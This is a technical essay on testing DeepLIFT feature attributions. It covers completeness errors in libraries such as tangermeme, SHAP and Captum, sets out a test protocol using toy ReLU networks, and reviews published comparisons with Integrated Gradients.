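Unrecognised layers are more dangerous because the run may finish normally. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates this with BPNet, a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. For BPNet's total binding output, the attributions summed to within 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the expected total. Its other output is a profile of binding along the sequence, which the test reduced to one number using a custom layer that multiplied logits by their softmax probabilities. tangermeme had no rule for that layer, and the sums were wrong by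 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the layer as nonlinear reduced the errors to below 10⁻⁶.

The incorrect attributions still highlighted the binding motif, so they looked reasonable. They also highlighted a weaker version of the motif, but the corrected attributions did not, and the predicted profile showed little sign of binding there. A biologist relying on the incorrect attributions could have reported a binding site that the model did not predict.

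tangermeme warned about the errors, but the version of Captum in the test did not. Captum's newer product rule should cover this layer. Small errors after registration do not prove that the credit is right either, because registering the layer credits each position's change to its own logit, even though the softmax makes every position depend on all the others.

The completeness check can show an error even when the attributions were calculated correctly. DNA attributions often need a correction because having one letter at a position rules out the other three. Captum applies this correction before it calculates the completeness error. For BPNet's total binding, this produced apparent errors of 2.3 to 3.8, while the errors without the correction were at rounding level.

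Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also has to be off. Otherwise the input and the reference effectively pass through different networks.

SHAP's check is stricter in one respect, because the TensorFlow code stops with an error if the sum is wrong by 0.01 or more. The PyTorch version has had a check on by default since October 2023, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. But SHAP averages over the references before comparing attributions with outputs, so errors for different references can cancel. A fixed limit of 0.01 is also too loose for a model whose output varies by 0.02 and may be too strict for one whose output is in the thousands.

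Users still run into these errors. SHAP's *Issues* page includes an April 2024 report of TensorFlow attributions that did not sum to the output. In another report that month, DeepExplainer warned that it did not recognise a layer called Chomp1d. That layer normally trims a sequence, which is a linear operation, so its ordinary gradient would be correct and the warning harmless. One project turned off the check for some of its tests, which removes the error message but does not change the attributions. A comment on GitHub acknowledges that the values might be inaccurate with the check off.

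### A test protocol

The tests below check first for software errors and then for weaknesses of the method itself. The limits for rounding errors come from tangermeme's measurements, and the other limits are suggestions that users should adapt to their model.

1. *Run a known example.* Code networks f and g with separate ReLUs and explain their outputs at (3, 1) with reference (0, 0). The test passes if Rescale gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f and 2 and −1 for g. If f gives 3 and −1, the library is using ordinary gradients.

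2. *Measure the completeness error.* Do this for every pair of input and reference, with dropout off and before any averaging or correction. In tangermeme's tests, rounding errors were typically around 10⁻⁷ on an ordinary processor and 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ on a graphics card, while missing rules usually caused errors above 0.01. The test passes if the error is below a thousandth of the change in output. If the output barely changes, compare the error with the sum of the absolute attributions instead. In doubtful cases, repeat the run with 64-bit numbers. This reduced BPNet's rounding errors to about 10⁻¹⁶, whereas an error from a missing rule would remain.

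3. *List hidden units whose reference pre-activation is near zero.* These are the units where attributions can jump or change steeply. Record z0 and z for every ReLU, and keep the units for which both are below 1% of the unit's usual range. For each one, add up the absolute contributions of its inputs, |wᵢΔxᵢ|, and multiply the total by the absolute value of the multiplier from the unit to the output. This estimates the size of the possible jump. For the outer unit of g at (3, 1.99), it is 2 + 1.99 = 3.99, although the output is only 0.01. The test passes if no estimate exceeds 5% of a typical change in output. Max-pooling layers need a separate check for neurons that tie for the largest activation.

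4. *Move the input across a boundary.* For each unit that fails the previous test, change one feature in small steps so that z passes through zero, and plot the attributions. Use 64-bit numbers and keep the same references throughout. Then compare points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on either side, dividing the total change in the attributions by the distance between the points. At (3, 2), this ratio levels off for f but keeps growing for g, whose attributions jump. A steep but continuous change can still be a problem. In the network between f and g with b = 0.99, the ratio levels off at about 200. The test passes only if the ratio levels off and the attributions hardly change over a distance that the user considers negligible.

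5. *Rewrite a layer in an equivalent form.* First double a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. This should change neither the output nor the Rescale attributions, so any difference beyond rounding points to a software error. Then try a rewrite that can change the attributions, such as replacing max-pooling with sums and ReLUs, and confirm on a sample of inputs that the outputs still match. The test passes if the attributions move by less than 10% of their total absolute size. Networks f and g fail, because at (3, 1) their attributions differ by a total of 1, which is half the total absolute size for f.

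6. *Compare with IG at an increasing number of steps.* Use the same reference and keep doubling the number of steps until IG's attributions change by less than 1% and add up to within 1% of the change in output. The test passes if DeepLIFT then differs from IG by less than 10% of the total absolute attribution.

The number of steps matters most when a unit is on for only a short part of the line, like the outer unit of f and g at (3, 1.9). There, sampling the gradient at the middle of each step gives:

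| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 20 steps | 0.300 | −0.190 | 0.110 |
| IG, 300 steps | 0.270 | −0.171 | 0.099 |
| IG, exact | 0.273 | −0.173 | 0.100 |
| DeepLIFT on f | 0.273 | −0.173 | 0.100 |
| DeepLIFT on g | 2.000 | −1.900 | 0.100 |

With 20 steps, IG differs from DeepLIFT on f by about 10%, but this difference comes entirely from IG's approximation and almost disappears with 300 steps. The difference on g remains however many steps IG uses. That difference does not prove that DeepLIFT divides credit wrongly, but a user needs evidence from outside both methods to conclude that x₁ contributed 2 rather than 0.27.

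## What tests on trained networks show

In tests on trained feed-forward networks, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule usually gives results similar to those of Integrated Gradients (IG), so the gap between networks f and g doesn't seem typical of ordinary classifiers. The tests show two other weaknesses more clearly, and IG shares both. Rescale and IG can miss a feature that RevealCancel finds, and deliberately altering an image can redirect their heatmaps. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that are now small or old. None compared DeepLIFT's attributions for two trained networks that compute the same function.

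### Agreement with Integrated Gradients

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test, *Sensitivity-n*, that doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the attributions sum to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a reference of zero. When n is 1, each attribution must equal the drop in output when that feature alone is set to zero.

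These requirements can conflict. For network f at (3, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₁'s attribution would have to be 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 2, so x₂'s attribution would have to be −1. These attributions add up to 0, but setting both features to zero lowers the output by 1, so they would have to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they studied can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the network behaves linearly.

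They therefore measured how close each method came. For each example, they drew 100 random groups of n features and correlated the groups' total attributions with the actual changes in output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over 1,000 examples per dataset. The networks included several MNIST digit classifiers, a CIFAR-10 classifier and Inception V3, a much larger network for photographs. A feed-forward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations, classified film reviews as positive or negative.

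DeepLIFT and IG agreed closely on the feed-forward networks, especially the simpler ones, but not on the LSTM. They disagreed on the LSTM because the tested version of DeepLIFT had no proper rule for products, which is not why they disagree on f and g.

Close agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem. All the methods gave equivalent results on the feed-forward review classifier because the network was almost linear, with each word contributing independently of the others. The axiom violations can't appear in such a network. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, poorly predicted whether a feature raised or lowered the output, so they could agree and still be wrong. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every attribution from one method would leave it unchanged.

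Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, compared the methods on hidden neurons. They used the MNIST classifier from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper and a version of IG that gives contributions to neurons. In each of the two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their reference activations and reset them to those activations. They then measured the change in the top class's logit, relative to the average logit, and compared it with the sum of the reset neurons' contributions. The error is the absolute difference between the two:

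| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| IG, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel on dense layers | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| Gradient × difference-from-reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |

The errors for Rescale and IG differ by less than 1%. Using RevealCancel on the dense layers reduces the error by 7% in the first layer and 43% in the second. This is probably because RevealCancel accounts for the effect of each group of inputs when the other is absent, which is closer to what happens when only some neurons return to their reference activations.

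In the last row of the table, multiplying the plain gradient by the difference-from-reference does as well as IG, even though it ignores saturation and does not satisfy completeness. The experiment is therefore unlikely to reveal a subtler difference between IG and Rescale. The running times are more informative, although better batching would speed up IG, according to the paper.

The paper also acknowledges that DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant and could give "slightly different results for functionally equivalent networks". The paper does not measure how much the results differ.

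### Turning one digit into another

The 2017 DeepLIFT paper tested whether attributions can identify the pixels that make an image look like one digit rather than another. For example, erasing part of an 8 can leave a 3. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured success by how far the difference between the two digits' logits shifted towards the target, over 1,000 images.

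RevealCancel did better than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing it with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. IG with either 5 or 10 steps did about as well as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues think this suggests that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on MNIST. If so, MNIST is poorly suited to testing whether the differences between DeepLIFT and IG matter in practice.

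The test has an advantage over most deletion experiments, because an erased pixel takes the background colour and the altered image can still look like a digit. But it can only erase parts of strokes. With a black reference, blank pixels always have an attribution of zero, so the test cannot show whether a method detects the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

### Finding two motifs in simulated DNA

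To test DeepLIFT on DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, so that they would know where the important letters were. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer to predict whether each sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both.

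In each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and summed the attributions within each match. A network cannot reliably answer the first question from one motif alone, so when both motifs are present, both should receive positive scores. A strong match whose attributions total zero or less therefore counts as a miss.

Rescale, IG and gradient × input occasionally missed TAL1 in this way. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel on the dense layer never did, and neither did Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation. However, Guided Backprop also gave TAL1 positive scores on the question about GATA1, where TAL1 is irrelevant.

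As with the minimum of two numbers, IG makes this mistake even though it satisfies implementation invariance, dummy and symmetry. Switching from DeepLIFT to IG would therefore not fix it, and for someone searching for motifs, it could matter more than any of DeepLIFT's violations of axioms that IG satisfies.

The simulation also showed the thresholding fault in a trained network. Under gradient × input, a motif's score jumped once the match reached a certain strength and then barely increased for better matches. The method could therefore score weak matches too highly, such as a chance CAGTTG where the TAL1 motif has CAGATG. DeepLIFT and IG scores rose more gradually.

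When a sequence contained several copies of a motif, RevealCancel divided the credit for the motif's presence among them. A low score for one copy can therefore mean that the sequence has other copies, rather than that the match is weak.

This is the strongest evidence for RevealCancel, but it comes from the method's developers and from sequences much simpler than real regulatory DNA. Crediting both motifs is also clearly right in this task, but not for every minimum.

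### Randomising the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested the more basic requirement that an explanation should change when the later layers of the network change. They used a check from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and compares the new heatmaps with the original. The last layer determines which class the network predicts, so a heatmap that stays the same when that layer's weights become random cannot be explaining the prediction.

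The study tested eight families of "modified backpropagation" methods, including LRP, Guided Backprop and DeepLIFT, which send relevance backwards by special rules instead of using the gradient. It used a small CIFAR-10 classifier and two standard photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images for each. Of these methods, only DeepLIFT passed. The others' heatmaps barely changed when the later layers were randomized, or when a randomly chosen class was explained instead of the correct one.

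Many of the failures have a simple mathematical cause. LRP's z⁺ rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer turns a pair of scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Two explanations that start out completely different soon become almost indistinguishable:

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
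|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of scores are proportional, so they look the same once the heatmap is scaled for display. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions. They also propagated random relevance scores backwards through the trained networks. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to gradient × input.

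Negative numbers can prevent this. If each layer turns (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), the two explanations stay at right angles through any number of layers. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight lets one affect the other, so the method does not lose the signs. The Rescale rule also keeps the signs of the weights.

To confirm the cause, Sixt and colleagues built an ablated version of DeepLIFT that used only positive weights for the positive part and only negative weights for the negative part. This stopped the two parts from mixing, and it made the method converge as fast as the worst methods.

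Randomising a network's weights changes its function, so the explanation should change too, whereas rewiring f into g leaves the function unchanged, and the axiom requires the explanation to stay the same. DeepLIFT passes the randomisation test but fails the comparison between f and g, so its attributions respond to weight changes that alter the function and also to some that don't. Passing the randomisation test rules out a heatmap that ignores the predicted class, but a method could pass and still divide the credit wrongly.

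### Images altered to change the explanation

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for imperceptible changes to an image that would alter its attributions but not its predicted label. They tested simple gradients, IG with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The images included 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly.

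The search took up to 300 small steps. Each step nudged every pixel in the direction that most increased the difference between the old and new attributions, while keeping it within a fixed distance of its original value. One version of the search lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the centre of the heatmap, and a third pushed the attributions into a chosen part of the image.

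The search succeeded against all three methods. It could move the attributions to areas that people would not consider relevant without changing the label. IG's axioms therefore did not prevent this. Later, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) searched for altered text inputs that make explanations of language classifiers fragile.

These are worst cases, since an algorithm that searches for the most damaging change will find failures that ordinary camera noise would rarely cause. The logits can also change while the predicted label stays the same. But Ghorbani and colleagues scaled the attribution scores for each image to add up to 1, so a change in their total cannot explain the result. They also ignored the signs of the scores, so the test would not register a pixel whose attribution only switched from positive to negative.

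### Stability under random noise

Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary instability instead. They added random noise to the inputs, recorded the average distance between the old and new attributions, which they call drift, and converted it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + drift)

A score of 1 means that the attributions did not change at all. They also compared attributions between successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The data were recordings of brain activity (EEG), movement-sensor readings and Norwegian electricity demand:

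| Data | DeepLIFT, noise | IG, noise | DeepLIFT, checkpoints | IG, checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.968 | 0.682 |
| Movement sensors | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.323 |
| Electricity demand | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.931 |

The paper's main table labels these numbers as drift, for which lower is better, but its appendices treat the same IG figures as scores, for which higher is better. The figures above seem to be scores. The checkpoint figures are probably cosine similarities, as one appendix describes them, because their column includes −0.29 for SHAP, and neither a drift nor a score can be negative.

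On that reading, DeepLIFT and IG are about equally stable under noise, and DeepLIFT is more stable between checkpoints on two of the three datasets. If DeepLIFT's dependence on wiring caused large random changes during training, we would expect it to be less stable than IG between checkpoints. But this is only indirect evidence about implementation invariance, because successive checkpoints compute different functions. An explanation that changes between them may correctly reflect a change in the model, and IG's lower stability could be due to greater sensitivity to such changes.

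An explanation can have a high stability score without being correct. Sengupta and colleagues include an explainer that gives the same attributions for every input. It has zero drift and a perfect score, but a model trained on its top-ranked features had an R² of about zero, so it predicted no better than a constant guess. Gradient × input scored only 0.21 for stability over time, yet the features it selected gave an R² of 0.87.

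In a separate test on electricity demand, the features that DeepLIFT ranked highest gave an R² of 0.69, against 0.72 for IG and 0.10 for random attributions. This suggests that both methods find useful features, but not that they divide credit correctly among them. The electricity model was also an LSTM, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed on LSTMs without a proper rule for products. If the 2026 implementation had no such rule, the attributions behind its noise score of 0.997 would not add up to the change in output.

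An average can hide a jump, as it does for networks f and g. Suppose both features receive random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At (3, 1), DeepLIFT's average drift is about 0.12 for f and 0.13 for g. Both networks therefore score 0.89, even though g's attributions jump at (3, 2) and f's do not.

The jump is easy to miss even closer to the boundary. At (3, 1.5), noise of this size switches g's outer unit off about once in 5,000 samples. Sengupta and colleagues used 500 samples, and the jump would not appear in about nine out of ten runs of that size. When the unit does switch off, the attributions fall from about 2 and −1.5 to zero. This changes the explanation for a user with one of those rare inputs, but it barely changes the average.

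### Separating boundary jumps from other instability

None of these experiments isolates jumps at activation boundaries. Ghorbani and colleagues come closest by attributing fragility to the many places where a network switches from one nearly linear piece to another. This explanation is exact for the simple gradient of a ReLU network, because that gradient changes only at boundaries. For the same reason, they had to replace the ReLU with a smooth approximation to guide their search, although they tested the resulting images on the original network.

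The explanation is less complete for DeepLIFT, whose multipliers can also change inside a region. A redirected DeepLIFT heatmap could come from a true jump, from a steep but continuous change at a unit whose reference pre-activation is close to zero, or from many small changes that add up. True jumps were possible in this experiment because SqueezeNet contains max-pooling layers and the reference for the photographs was a single uniform colour, which together produce exact ties on the reference. The experiment did not measure how much these ties contributed.

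One could test whether jumps are responsible by moving in a straight line from an original image to its altered version and recording the attributions and every unit's pre-activation along the way. If they are, most of the change in attributions should occur at a few points, each where a unit's pre-activation reaches zero and is also zero on the reference. As a control, one could repeat the run and change only the reference, by a small amount that moves its pre-activations away from zero. True jumps should then become steep slopes, while attribution changes caused by the network's response to the altered image should mostly remain.
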